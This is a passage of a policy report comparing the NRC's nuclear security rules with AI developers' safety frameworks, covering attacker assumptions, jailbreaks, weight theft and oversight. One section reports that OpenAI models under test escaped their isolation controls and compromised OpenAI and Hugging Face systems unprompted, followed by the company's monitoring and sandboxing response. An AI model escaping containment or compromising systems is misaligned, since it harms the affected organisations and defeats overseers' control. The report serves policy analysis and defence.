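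The staff also planned two changes that did not need a vote. They would evaluate a scoring system, then being developed by the industry, that limits how many of the DBT's features a scenario can combine. They would also stop live testing of some tactics that are hard to simulate fairly. DOE already uses a similar scoring system, and the staff argued that it would keep scenarios realistic for private guards. They conceded that it could create a "perception" that exercises do not test the full DBT. That perception would be correct for any one exercise, because the guards would face only some of what the DBT allows. Varying the scenarios over several exercises could make up for this, but it would take a long time at a plant that has one exercise every three years.

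The main dispute was over conflicts of interest. In the Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026), Lyman compared the future exercises to professional wrestling and said they would violate the law Congress passed in 2005. Jeremy Groom, a senior NRC official, told the American Nuclear Society that the agency would still choose the target and that licensees would add realism because "they know their facilities better than we do". The NRC told Reuters reporter Gardner that moving from pass-or-fail exercises to training meant concerns about conflicts of interest "are significantly reduced".

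The NRC has a point, because a licensee has less reason to arrange an easy win if losing no longer counts as a failure. But it still has some reason, since a weakness that an exercise exposes can be expensive to fix. Dropping the labels also removes the best public measure of how well the guards perform. The staff noted that the annual report to Congress would have to change because the NRC would no longer formally decide the outcomes. The commissioners told the staff to adjust oversight promptly if performance declined significantly, but without the labels a decline will be harder to see, just as licensees take over the exercises.

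It is unclear whether the plan is legal. The law requires the NRC to "conduct" evaluations that include force-on-force exercises, and the agency could argue that observing a licensee's exercise is part of conducting an evaluation. The NRC's lawyers had no objection to the staff's paper, but that paper still had the NRC leading the exercises.

### The June 2026 proposal

The NRC published its proposed security rule on 26 June 2026 and gave the public until 27 July to comment. The rule would still require plants to protect against the DBT for radiological sabotage, but it would change much of what that protection involves.

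At present, guards must prevent significant damage to the reactor core and sabotage of spent fuel. Under the proposal, they would have to prevent a release of radiation that exposes a person outside the plant to more than 25 rem, five times what a nuclear worker may normally receive in a year. The limit applies to a person at the site boundary over any two hours, and to a person at the outer edge of a wider low-population zone over the whole release. The NRC already uses this limit to judge reactor designs and sites.

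The change makes sense for new designs, some of which have no conventional core to damage. For existing reactors, it removes a safety margin. At Three Mile Island in 1979, much of the fuel melted but little radiation escaped. Lyman argues that under the new objective, terrorists could deliberately cause such an accident without the NRC counting it as radiological sabotage. That reading of the objective seems right. Preventing core damage is safer because an operator can't be sure in advance that a melting core will stay contained, especially if attackers are still inside the plant.

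A licensee that adopts the new objective would look for "achievable target sets". A target set is achievable if it meets three conditions:

- the attackers in the DBT are capable of disabling it;
- once the attackers can no longer interfere, operators could not repair or offset the damage before a release above the dose limits;
- losing it would lead irreversibly to such a release.

The result would determine how much security the plant needs. If it has no achievable target sets even without guards, alarms or operator action, it would be exempt from most of the main security rule, though it would still need cyber protection and background checks. If it has none only because of such measures, it would have to make sure they work when needed. If it has any achievable target sets, the full rule would apply.

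This rewards companies for designing reactors that are hard to sabotage, which is better than adding guards later. But the first condition ties the result to the current DBT. If the NRC later assumes a more capable attacker, a plant with no achievable target sets could then have one. The plants that gain most from the exemption would need the largest security changes, because they might have no armed guards to strengthen.

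The proposal would also remove the minimum of ten armed responders at each plant and let each licensee determine how many it needs. A licensee could rely partly on police or other outside armed responders, or entirely on them if the commissioners approve in advance. In the Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026), Lyman objects that police have other priorities, may arrive late and lack the training for this kind of attack.

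How serious this is depends on the plant's design. A reactor that takes many hours to reach a dangerous state may be able to wait for the police, but a plant whose vital equipment is minutes from the fence cannot. A licensee would also be depending on police it does not employ or control.

Smaller changes would cut training from four tactical drills a year to two, and each guard would take part in a full exercise once every three years instead of every year. Operators of some spent fuel stores outside a reactor's protected area could choose rules that would no longer require them to protect against the DBT. Lyman welcomes one change that would tighten the rules by requiring stricter protection against theft for a more highly enriched fuel that many small new reactors would use.

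### Savings and credible risks

The NRC estimates that the rule would save $561 million over 30 years if future savings are discounted at 7 percent a year, or $1.01 billion at 3 percent. Industry would receive more than 99 percent of the savings. The estimate covers the whole rule, including changes to drug testing and spent fuel storage, and comes to between $45 million and $52 million a year. Even if all of that went to the 55 operating plants, each would save less than $1 million a year on average.

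Lyman says the clear objective is to let owners "slash" their spending on security. The modest average suggests that the NRC does not expect most existing plants to dismiss many guards. But a few plants could make deep cuts without changing the average much, and the rule would let each licensee decide which options to use.

The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, defended the proposal in a press release (NRC, 2026), saying that the existing regulations reflected "the threats and technologies of the past" and that the new ones would focus on credible risks. Modern cameras, for example, can detect an intruder in less light than the current rule requires, so a fixed lighting level may no longer be useful. That is a good reason to replace a prescriptive rule with a performance-based one, but it doesn't justify accepting a damaged core. The case for fewer exercises relies mainly on the guards' past performance,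 which the exercises helped to produce.

The NRC also stresses that existing plants already comply with the proposed rule and would not have to change anything, so no plant would automatically lose a guard when the rule took effect. But the new rule is less demanding if every plant that meets the old rule also meets the new one, and some plants that would fail the old rule can pass the new one. The NRC's real argument is that the requirements it would remove add little protection. That may be true of many of them, but the agency has to show it for each one.

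The security rule was still a proposal in late October 2026. *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) reported on 28 October that the NRC had finalised its first major change to reactor regulations under the executive order, a rule on the use of government test data in licence applications. No final security rule appears to have followed by early December. The NRC could change its inspections before the security rule was final. It issued a new force-on-force procedure on 5 June, and most of its wider inspection changes were due to take effect on 1 July.

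### Attacker, harm, confidence and test

A regulator can change the assumed attacker, the harm a plant must prevent, the required confidence, or the test. The hypothetical plant from the start of this report scored 0.48 against the stronger attackers but needed 0.8. Any of these changes could widen or narrow that gap, even if the plant's defenses stayed the same.

| What changes | NRC example | Effect on the invented plant |
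| --- | --- | --- |
| Attacker | The larger force assumed in 2003 | Against the old, weaker attackers, it scores 0.81 and passes |
| Harm | The proposed dose limits | If the equipment behind the inner door could not cause a large enough release, that route no longer counts |
| Confidence | The 2016 decision on assurance, if it lowered the standard | If the required level fell to 0.45, a score of 0.48 would pass |
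| Test | The 2026 vote on exercises | It still scores 0.48, but has nearly an even chance of winning a single exercise |

The number of attackers and their weapons are secret, but the dose limits, the wording on assurance and the number of exercises are public. Lyman could therefore criticise the 2026 changes in much more detail than anyone could criticise the secret figures in 2003.

The legal obstacles also depend on whether the NRC is adding or relaxing a duty. To impose a new duty on an existing plant, the NRC must pass the cost test in the backfit rule or find that an exception applies. A relaxation that licensees may adopt or ignore is not a backfit, so the cost test does not apply, although the NRC must still find that plants remain adequately protected.

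A stronger assumed attacker makes a plant safer only if the other three conditions hold. The NRC could enlarge the attacking force in its secret documents in 2029, but guards would first face that force in an exercise the licensee runs, with no official result.

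## The attackers that AI developers say they plan for, 2024 to 2026

No regulator writes a DBT for AI developers. The companies that build the most capable models choose their own assumed attackers and describe them in varying detail in public documents called safety frameworks. A framework sets out which dangerous abilities the company tests for and what protection it will add when a model has them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and Google measure their security against a scale of attackers from RAND, an American non-profit research organisation.

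### Five classes of thief

RAND (2024) examined how to stop people from stealing a model's weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine what it can do. Training a leading model costs a great deal, but a thief who copies the weights can run the model cheaply and without the developer's restrictions or monitoring. The researchers interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them from leading AI companies, and built their scale in four steps:

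1. They sorted attackers into five classes by skill and resources. These run from amateurs and opportunistic professionals, through crime syndicates and insiders, to the routine operations of the best state hackers and finally their top-priority operations.
2. They listed 38 ways to steal weights, including cracking passwords, bribing staff and a military takeover.
3. They asked the experts how feasible each method was for each class, on a scale from 1 to 5.
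4. They defined five security levels, one for each class of attacker. A defence against a method belongs to the lowest level whose attackers could feasibly use that method, which means a score above 1.

Eight of the methods, for example, scored 1 for the three weakest classes and more than 1 for at least one of the two strongest. Defences against these methods belong at level 4 or 5, so a company aiming for level 3 can leave them out.

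This resembles a threat assessment with a list of defences attached. It differs from a DBT because RAND does not decide which class of attacker a developer must be able to defeat.

The scores are rough, and the experts largely agreed about the weaker attackers but disagreed about the strongest ones. Each score is an estimate of the chance that one operation succeeds against an average technology company with ordinary security, so the risk is higher if many people try. RAND warned that the scores described what was feasible at the time and that some could change substantially.

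RAND defines each security level by the attackers it is meant to stop, so the same level can become harder to reach as attackers improve. If criminals learn a method that only states could use in 2024, a company needs more defences to meet level 3. A company that only follows RAND's 2024 list of measures would miss that need. Google avoids this problem, at least on paper, by adopting the goals behind the levels rather than the specific measures.

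A follow-up study, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), applied the five attacker classes to the techniques and know-how that make models better. It found 44 ways for these insights to leak. Weights can stay on a few guarded servers, but an insight may be in code, in a document or in a researcher's memory, and an employee can give it away in conversation at a conference. Experts consulted for the study considered leaks through people highly feasible for every class. Even a weak attacker may obtain an insight by luck, so excluding states from the assumed attackers makes less difference for insights than for weights.

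Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest separating staff into groups that each know only part of the work. The top two levels could also require government-standard vetting and limits on researchers' travel, which a company might not manage without government help. A company may choose level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights. They leave that choice to the company and describe only what each level would require.

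### The thief and the customer

RAND's 2024 scale covers thieves but not customers who misuse a model through ordinary access, for example by asking for help with a weapon or a cyber attack. Developers try to stop this misuse by training the model to refuse and by running classifiers, which are separate programs that detect dangerous requests. Techniques for getting around these safeguards are called jailbreaks.

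A threat assumption about theft has to specify the thief's resources, hacking skills and inside help. An assumption about misuse has to specify how much expertise the misuser lacks and could get from the model, and how good the misuser is at jailbreaking. These are easy to confuse, but someone with little scientific training may still be able to copy a jailbreak from a more skilled person. Developers describe the misuser's expertise in much more detail than the misuser's skill at jailbreaking.

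The two premises also depend on each other. Someone who steals the weights and publishes them gives anyone who wants to misuse the model a copy without the classifiers, and the developer can't take it back. A company that assumes it faces only weak thieves is therefore also assuming that no stronger thief will pass the model on.

### Anthropic names states but does not promise to stop them

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has the most detailed list of attackers. The version in force since 8 July links those attackers to what a model can do.

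| What the model can do | Attackers the developer should withstand |
| --- | --- |
| Help people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons | Individuals and small teams, and opportunistic thieves |
| Replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Well-resourced teams, as customers or as thieves |
| Automate AI research or greatly speed it up | Any user or team, including those backed by top-tier states, and insiders up to the company's chief executive |

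In the first two rows, Anthropic is concerned with weapons that could cause a catastrophe. It uses "well-resourced team" to mean something like a programme with millions of dollars and recent graduates of top doctoral programmes.

The right-hand column lists recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally", because a company that stopped to protect its models could be overtaken by less careful ones. It promises to keep its own protections at least as strong as the current ones, which it calls ASL-3. It expects these to meet the recommendation in the first row but gives no guarantee. For the last row, it promises to research security against the world's best-resourced attackers and to keep central records of its AI development that could reveal a malicious insider.

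Even the security Anthropic recommends may be too weak against the attackers it names. Anthropic thinks a model that automates AI research would probably need security roughly in line with RAND's level 4. RAND matched that level to the routine operations of state hackers, but such a model would surely be a top-priority target. Anthropic adds that the security should suit the strongest plausible attackers, which could mean going beyond level 4.

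Anthropic also says that if credible safety rules bound the whole industry, those subject to them would not have to treat each other as threats to their model weights. Unlike the 1967 nuclear exclusion of enemy states, this exclusion depends on whether the rules actually restrain the potential attackers, which is a better test but difficult to apply.

### Google excludes states partly because of cost

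Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), developed by Google DeepMind, recommends "Security Level 2+" for models that could enable severe misuse. This is RAND's level 2 plus measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. Examples include background checks, staff who specialise in insider risk, and mock attacks that imitate a well-resourced group.

Google accepts that state hackers might want a model that greatly assists cyber attacks, but it recommends security no higher than level 2+ for such a model. It reasons that defenders could use AI to protect themselves after a theft and that stronger security would slow innovation. Critics can dispute this trade-off because Google states it openly, whereas the NRC denied that cost influenced its choice of attackers.

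Google's reasoning about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons is less convincing. Google argues that the people who would gain most from a model's help have low to medium resources, so they are unlikely to be able to steal the weights. But a more capable thief could sell or publish the weights, and Google acknowledges that a leak could be highly damaging.

Google recommends RAND's security level 4 for a model that can fully automate the work of its AI researchers, provided the whole field adopts that level. None of these recommendations is a firm minimum, and Google may accept weaker security if it matches what other developers apply to similar models.

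### OpenAI names insiders but no class of outsider

OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to meet legal requirements. The document lists security measures including encryption, access controls and staff screening. It names insiders as a threat but no class of outside attacker, so readers can't tell whether OpenAI plans for criminals, states or both. OpenAI describes the document as a public summary of a fuller framework, so the unpublished version may specify which.

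OpenAI is more specific about whom a model might help. In its middle tier for biological and chemical threats, the model gives meaningful help to novices, people with a basic relevant technical background. In the top tier, the model could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or do the work itself without human intervention. For cyber attacks, the middle tier refers to small organisations.

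These tiers describe who would benefit if the safeguards failed, but don't specify which attackers the safeguards can stop. For its two higher thresholds, Anthropic does recommend safeguards that make even well-resourced attackers unlikely to jailbreak a model reliably.

States also misuse models as customers. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reports that attackers linked to China, Iran, Russia and North Korea have used advanced agents to find targets, break into systems and take data. A company that does not plan for theft by states may still have to deal with them as users.

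### How the assumed attackers changed

| Date and company | Before | After | Stated reason | Recheck of released models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 2024, Anthropic | Basic security standard covered distillation | Standard no longer covers it | Models under this standard were not yet dangerous enough | Not mentioned |
| May 2025, Anthropic | ASL-3 excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" | ASL-3 excludes all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders | Theft by employees adds little to the risk | Not mentioned |
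| April 2026, Google | RAND's level 2 for misuse thresholds | Level 2+ | To protect against insiders and non-state attackers | Not mentioned |
| August 2026, OpenAI | Monitoring concentrated on the riskiest internal work | Monitoring of all training by trial and error and all evaluations that use tools, for its most capable models | A security incident and a more capable model | Research work only |

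Distillation means training a new model to imitate the answers of an existing one, which can reproduce many of its abilities without anyone stealing the weights. Anthropic dropped distillation from the basic standard but said it remained a concern for more capable models. The same revision changed how much effort testers should put into drawing out a model's dangerous abilities. The old policy specified an amount, for example 1 percent of computing power, while the new one required testers to match the effort expected from potential adversaries. Testers therefore have to work harder when adversaries do, even if the policy stays the same.

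### Insiders out and insiders in

The May 2025 change narrowed the range of attackers that Anthropic's policy covered. Anthropic made the change by amending a footnote and describes it as a "minor revision" in its list of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026). The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (Anthropic, 2025) kept the same general commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without measures to hold risks to acceptable levels.

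Anthropic defended the exclusion by saying that, for weapons, its main worry was large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, which it thought was more likely to result from a widely shared jailbreak than from theft. It added that few employees could steal the model, so those who could did not change the risk much. For models that automate AI research, it was worried about sabotage by the AI system itself, which does not require theft.

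The comparison with jailbreaks is reasonable, since many more people can try to jailbreak a model than can steal it from inside. But a company can often repair its safeguards after a jailbreak, while it can't recover weights that even one employee has published. Theft is less likely because few employees are able to steal a model, but it would be just as harmful. RAND's experts had generally agreed that insiders were a significant source of risk and that companies should work hard to counter them.

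Anthropic first applied ASL-3 to a released model, Claude Opus 4, eight days after the change, so no released model had to meet the broader version of the standard. The timing gives outsiders a reason to ask whether Anthropic changed the standard to make it easier to meet, though it doesn't prove that. Anthropic published the old scope, the new one and its reasons, which is more than the NRC's commissioners did when they removed two weapons in 2003.

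The changelog does not name the people who approved the exclusion. Under the current policy, the chief executive and a designated safety official propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body within the company's governance structure. No outside regulator has to agree to the changes.

Eleven months later, Google did the opposite and added insiders to the attackers it says it plans for. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a member of the AI governance research organisation GovAI, praises the change because people increasingly recognise insiders as a serious risk to AI companies. It also criticises Google for relying on its own judgement, with little outside accountability, and for not saying who can block a release. Google says only that the "appropriate corporate governance bodies" review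 its updates.

Google still treats insiders differently depending on what they might do. It added measures against insiders stealing or altering a model, but considers its basic controls sufficient against employees misusing one. Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from a standard that concerned theft. Both companies therefore assume a limited insider threat in some cases, Google for misuse and Anthropic for theft.

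### When a rival's release counts

Frameworks also let a company accept more risk because of what its competitors do. Fortune (2025) reported one such change in the April 2025 revision of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's main policy on severe risks. OpenAI had previously said it would not release a model that posed more than a "medium risk". After the revision, it could consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released something similar. Safety experts were split, and several praised OpenAI for voluntarily publishing the update.

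Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite went further in separating what the company promised from what it thought safety required. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the original policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. Anthropic now says it would delay a highly capable model in some cases, such as when it clearly leads its competitors, and that it remains free to pause in others. If it relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models make the risk unavoidable, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must explicitly approve the decision.

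If a rival has already released an equally capable model with weak safeguards, a misuser may use that one, so restricting a second model achieves less. But a nuclear regulator would not let one plant weaken its defences because a neighbouring plant had done so. The rival's release also gives more people access to dangerous help, which is a reason to reconsider how capable the attackers are.

Competition can also lead to stronger protection. Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match a competitor's better safeguards if it can do so at a similar cost. Google may require stronger safeguards if incidents show that people often try to misuse a particular kind of model. These provisions work only if someone notices such changes outside the company and decides that they matter.

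### The Hugging Face incident

In the summer of 2026, the danger came from OpenAI's own models rather than from a thief or a customer. OpenAI was testing how well the models could carry out cyber attacks and had reduced their safeguards for the test. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* reports that the models got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face.

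The nearest equivalent in a nuclear DBT is the insider, because the models were already inside the company's systems. According to the commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the framework's 2025 version probably called for safeguards against misaligned models (ones that act against their developer's intentions) when OpenAI used models with strong cyber skills widely inside the company. But the incident happened during an evaluation, so a rule about widespread internal use was a poor fit.

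OpenAI described its response on 18 August in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Early evidence that an unreleased model, Astra, might have critical cyber abilities had made the problem more urgent. The company took several steps:

- It stopped running its leading models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then checked each piece of work before letting it resume.
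- It required stronger isolation, designed so that one compromised program would not by itself give access to the internet or other internal networks.
- It paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run remained on hold.
- It expanded its automated monitoring. If staff cannot rule out a serious alert within 30 minutes, they are expected to pause the activity.

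OpenAI said the monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as running the models it covers. In mid-August, a significant number of projects had yet to meet the new security requirements. The recheck covered internal work, and OpenAI did not mention re-examining models that customers were already using. That omission is understandable for the isolation controls, which protect research systems. But an incident showing that models can escape their restrictions could also weaken the safety case for a released model that uses tools.

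OpenAI changed its safeguards before it changed the policy behind them, the Preparedness Framework. It announced that it would "evolve" the framework, and Constantin (2026) reported this as a rewrite in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. The NRC also changed safeguards first after September 2001, but its interim measures were legally binding, while OpenAI's were self-imposed. OpenAI did not name who had approved the changes.

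Abdullahi, in *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, questioned whether the emergency safeguards would become permanent requirements. OpenAI's later statements partly answer this. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that Astra had reached the critical threshold and would need stronger safeguards. In November, in *Managing frontier AI risk*, it described sandboxing and monitoring as part of its normal approach. These public descriptions of the company's practice are useful, but a company can change its practice more easily than a requirement. OpenAI has also urged governments to require developers to secure the systems they control.

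### What the law requires

Companies can voluntarily sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Those that sign agree to specify which attackers their security is meant to stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders. Each company judges which other attackers to expect. Google's level 2+ covers the same two groups, so the Code may have influenced it, although Google does not give that as its reason.

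California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. They must describe how they protect unreleased model weights from people inside and outside the company, but the law does not require them to specify which class of attacker those protections are meant to stop. GovAI also lists New York's RAISE Act among the laws that built on developers' own frameworks.

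METR (2025), a group that evaluates AI models, published a template for a framework, with sample wording and blanks for a company to fill in. The template is based mainly on the Code and partly on the California law, but METR warned that it might not fully comply with either. METR also did not claim that the template would reduce risks to an acceptable level. The template behind the nuclear security plans of 2004 had a similar weakness.

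The rules on updating a risk assessment are a closer match for the nuclear problem of a plant that stays the same while its attackers get stronger. OpenAI writes that the Code requires it to update its report on a model if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" the basis for accepting the risk. Its examples are further training that changes the model's abilities, new uses that increase the risk, and a serious incident. A new jailbreak or a better-equipped class of attacker could also meet this test, but OpenAI lists neither.

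OpenAI must also decide every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It may decide against an update if the model's abilities have not materially changed since the last one, if it plans to release a more capable model within a month, or if it considers the model similarly safe or safer. The first exemption is the most worrying, because an unchanged model may still have become more dangerous if attackers have better tools or techniques. The general duty to update would still apply, but only if someone at the company recognised that the attackers had improved.

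OpenAI already accepts the reasoning behind this concern. It treats a single test result as a lower bound on what a model can do, because people may later find ways to get more out of the model. It also records the foreseeable conditions that might undermine its reasons for accepting a risk. If those conditions include specific changes in attackers, the company knows what to watch for.

OpenAI promises to assess its whole framework at least every twelve months, considering factors such as new laws, changes in models, better safeguards and incidents elsewhere in the industry. It publishes material changes, with its reasons, within 30 days. Google reviews its framework at least once a year, and sooner if it has reasonable grounds to think that something has materially undermined the framework.

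Anthropic publishes a risk report covering all its released models every three to six months, which is more often than the IAEA suggests reviewing a DBT. A model can therefore come up for review even when nothing about it has changed. Between reports, Anthropic commits to an extra analysis only when it has a significantly more capable or riskier model, not when attackers suddenly improve.

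## Applying the nuclear procedure to an AI system whose threats have changed

An invented case shows what a developer could do when attackers improve but its model stays the same. In January a company releases a model with a safety case about one catastrophic harm. The company accepts that someone who got around its safeguards could use the model to help cause the harm. But it argues that this person would still need about $10 million for specialists, equipment and computing, and that nobody likely to try could spend more than about $3.3 million. These two estimates form the threat premise, which has a threefold margin because the attack costs about three times what the richest assumed attacker can spend.

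By April, the model, its classifiers and its test results have not changed since January. But other AI tools have become cheaper and better, and attackers can use them for work that used to need specialists, so the premise may no longer be true.

The nuclear record suggests seven steps: a trigger, an independent threat assessment, a division of responsibility between the developer and the state, interim measures, a deadline, a retest, and tiered disclosure. Matching these steps to today's AI organisations is an inference, since none has agreed to such a procedure.

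### How long the margin could last

The research group Epoch AI found that the cost of reaching a given score on a benchmark, a standard test for AI models, falls about 13-fold a year (Roodman and Bye, 2026, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*). Its longer analysis, *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), covers five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill since 2023.

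Neither publication applies the figure to attackers, so doing that is an assumption. If the whole cost of the attack fell 13-fold a year, $10 million would become about $770,000 after one year and $59,000 after two. The time until the margin disappears is:

months = 12 × ln(margin) / ln(yearly fall)

For a threefold margin and a 13-fold fall, this gives 12 × 1.10 / 2.56, or about five months.

The rate is uncertain. Roodman and Bye found a 75-fold yearly fall when a level of performance was new and a 4.7-fold yearly fall two years later. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a lower overall estimate of fivefold to tenfold. The result also depends on how much of the attacker's spending AI affects. The table shows results under several assumptions.

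| Assumption | Cost after one year | Threefold margin lasts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The whole cost falls 75-fold a year | $130,000 | 3 months |
| The whole cost falls 13-fold a year | $770,000 | 5 months |
| The whole cost falls fivefold a year | $2 million | 8 months |
| $7 million falls 13-fold a year, $3 million stays | $3.5 million | 14 months |
| $5 million falls 13-fold a year, $5 million stays | $5.4 million | Indefinitely |

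The last two rows matter more than the dispute over the rate. Cheaper AI does not lower the cost of premises, materials and travel, and if these make up half the cost of the attack, someone with $3.3 million can never afford it.

Benchmark prices are a weak proxy even for the part of the work that AI can do. Roodman and Bye call benchmarks an "imperfect proxy" for what AI costs in the market. One reader commented under their article that open-ended work also involves retries, checking and human approval, and expected its cost to fall much more slowly. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 test of six models on the group's own tasks. None of them, including those with the best benchmark scores, met the standard the group expects of an employee.

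A more basic problem is that AI may account for only a tiny share of the attacker's costs. Roodman and Bye report that the cost of scoring 75 percent on a PhD-level science test fell 725-fold in under 18 months, from 30 cents a question to four hundredths of a cent. If an attacker spends $10,000 of the $10 million on AI, a drop that large cuts the total by less than 0.1 percent. The attack becomes much cheaper only when AI can replace the specialists, which depends on models' capabilities rather than their price.

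The cost could also fall much faster than the benchmark figures suggest. A new model may suddenly be able to do a specialist's job, and a jailbreak can spread in a day. The five-month figure is therefore useful for deciding how often to check the premise, but not for predicting when the premise will fail.

Nuclear revisions have been much slower. The NRC's versions of the power-plant DBT date from 1977, 1994, 2003 and 2007, and the public wording has not changed since. Plants did not have to be ready for the new attackers until just over three years after September 2001. Over that time, a cost of $10 million that fell 13-fold each year would drop to about $3,000, which is so low that it mainly shows the rate cannot apply to a whole attack for that long. Even a fivefold yearly fall would leave only about $64,000.

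A margin has to last through the whole response, including the wait for the next review. Suppose the company reviews the premise every six months, takes a month to decide and needs two months to fix its safeguards. Attackers may then have nine months to improve before the fixes are in place. The company would need a margin of almost sevenfold if costs fell 13-fold a year, and of 3.3-fold if they fell fivefold a year. Reviewing every three months would reduce these margins to 3.6-fold and 2.2-fold.

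### The trigger

The company could put a trigger in its safety case before release, such as a promise to reopen the case if the estimated cost of the attack falls below $5 million. If the cost falls 13-fold a year, this would happen in April, a little over three months after release and less than two months before the margin was gone. With a numerical trigger, someone would also have to keep estimating the cost.

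Some events should reopen the case regardless of the latest estimate, as in the IAEA's guide. For the company, these could include a widely shared jailbreak, a strong new open-weight model or a misuse incident at a competitor.

The developer is best placed to notice attempts to misuse its own model, but outside researchers, competitors and the police may hear of new techniques first. A developer can also miss problems in its own safeguards. According to the blog commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that it had taken eleven months to notice a gap in its classifiers, and it retroactively raised its risk rating for known chemical and biological weapons.

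This is a reason to hold regular reviews as well as reviews prompted by triggers. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) argues for periodic assessments of a whole company instead of one-off checks at each model release. The invented company would have passed a release check in January, and nothing would have prompted another. Periodic reports also go out of date. Anthropic published its August report in mid-August but covered only the period up to 15 July. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Mowshowitz considered this gap long.

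A company and an outside reviewer can also disagree about whether events have reached the trigger. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe through automated AI research, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An early warning is useful only if it comes before the danger, so a developer that is reluctant to acknowledge one loses most of the benefit. The invented company should also let an outside assessor reopen the case.

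### Who assesses the attackers

The assessors have to estimate what resources someone would need to cause the harm today if they could use any available model. The developer knows its own model and customers, intelligence agencies know which groups might try to cause the harm, and specialists know which parts of the work are hard.

*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance* (Case Lackner and Kara, 2025) describes an attempt to bring together AI developers and nuclear security experts, who had previously had little contact. In two online meetings and a series of consultations, they discussed how AI might help someone attack a nuclear facility. Case Lackner and Kara conclude that nuclear operators and regulators can assess some of the risk themselves but need developers' help to keep up with what AI can do.

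The participants generally expected AI to help attackers choose targets and plan attacks faster, rather than create new kinds of attack. Some doubted that the newest models added much. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, funded the work, but the conclusion that each side needs the other's knowledge is hard to dispute. For the invented company, these experts would have to settle how much of the $10 million AI can affect, a question that matters more than the exact rate.

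METR or the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, could lead the assessment. METR has more access than most outsiders. In October 2026, Anthropic began giving six METR staff nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk team, and Anthropic has no veto over their risk analysis, according to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). The UK institute is better placed to obtain intelligence about attackers.

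Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared evaluators embedded in AI companies to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison, arguing that METR has too few staff and too many social ties to AI companies, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong ties to company employees and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees.

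Gyges is right about authority, since a bank supervisor's power comes from the law. But authority matters less for this step than the assessors' ties, because they only have to produce an honest estimate. When the range is wide, sympathy can influence where in it their estimate falls. The company could reduce this problem by commissioning two separate estimates and publishing both. It should also follow GAO's advice to the NRC and separate the people who estimate the threat from those who estimate the cost of new safeguards.

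Suppose the assessors finish in May and estimate that the attack now costs between $2 million and $5 million. The richest assumed attacker has $3.3 million, which is within that range, so the assessors cannot tell whether the premise is still true. That doubt is enough to undermine the safety case.

### What the developer owes and what the state owes

The NRC asks what private guards can reasonably be expected to defeat and leaves stronger attackers mainly to the state. A similar test would make the AI company responsible for what it controls, such as who may use the model, what the classifiers block, how staff respond to suspicious accounts and how well the company guards the model weights. The state can investigate suspects, restrict dangerous materials and help likely targets protect themselves.

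A developer can close a suspicious account but can't search a workshop, so it would be unreasonable to make the developer solely responsible for stopping a group with several million dollars. But if the developer assumes in its safety case that the police will notice anyone spending that much, it needs evidence that the police are looking. The NRC's small DBT of the 1970s depended on a similar assumption.

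The company could ask the relevant agencies in writing which attackers they accept responsibility for stopping, and list the answers in the safety case. If no agency accepts responsibility for a group of attackers, the company should assume that nobody else is stopping them. It would then have to strengthen its own safeguards or acknowledge the remaining risk. The list would be much like the one in the IAEA's 2009 guide and would take the company very little effort.

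### Interim measures and a deadline

The company should act in April, when the trigger is reached, without waiting for the assessors. The NRC similarly ordered interim measures before it had revised its design basis threat. The company could limit the system's riskiest abilities to customers whose identity it has checked, block more borderline requests and have staff review more alerts.

AI developers can add protections faster than power companies can. A change to a model on the developer's own servers can reach every customer within hours, while nuclear plants after 2001 had to wait for concrete and bullet-resistant steel. But legitimate users would lose access or get more refusals, and their complaints would put pressure on the developer to drop the measures early. Like the NRC, the developer could promise to keep the measures in place until the model passes a retest against the stronger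 attackers.

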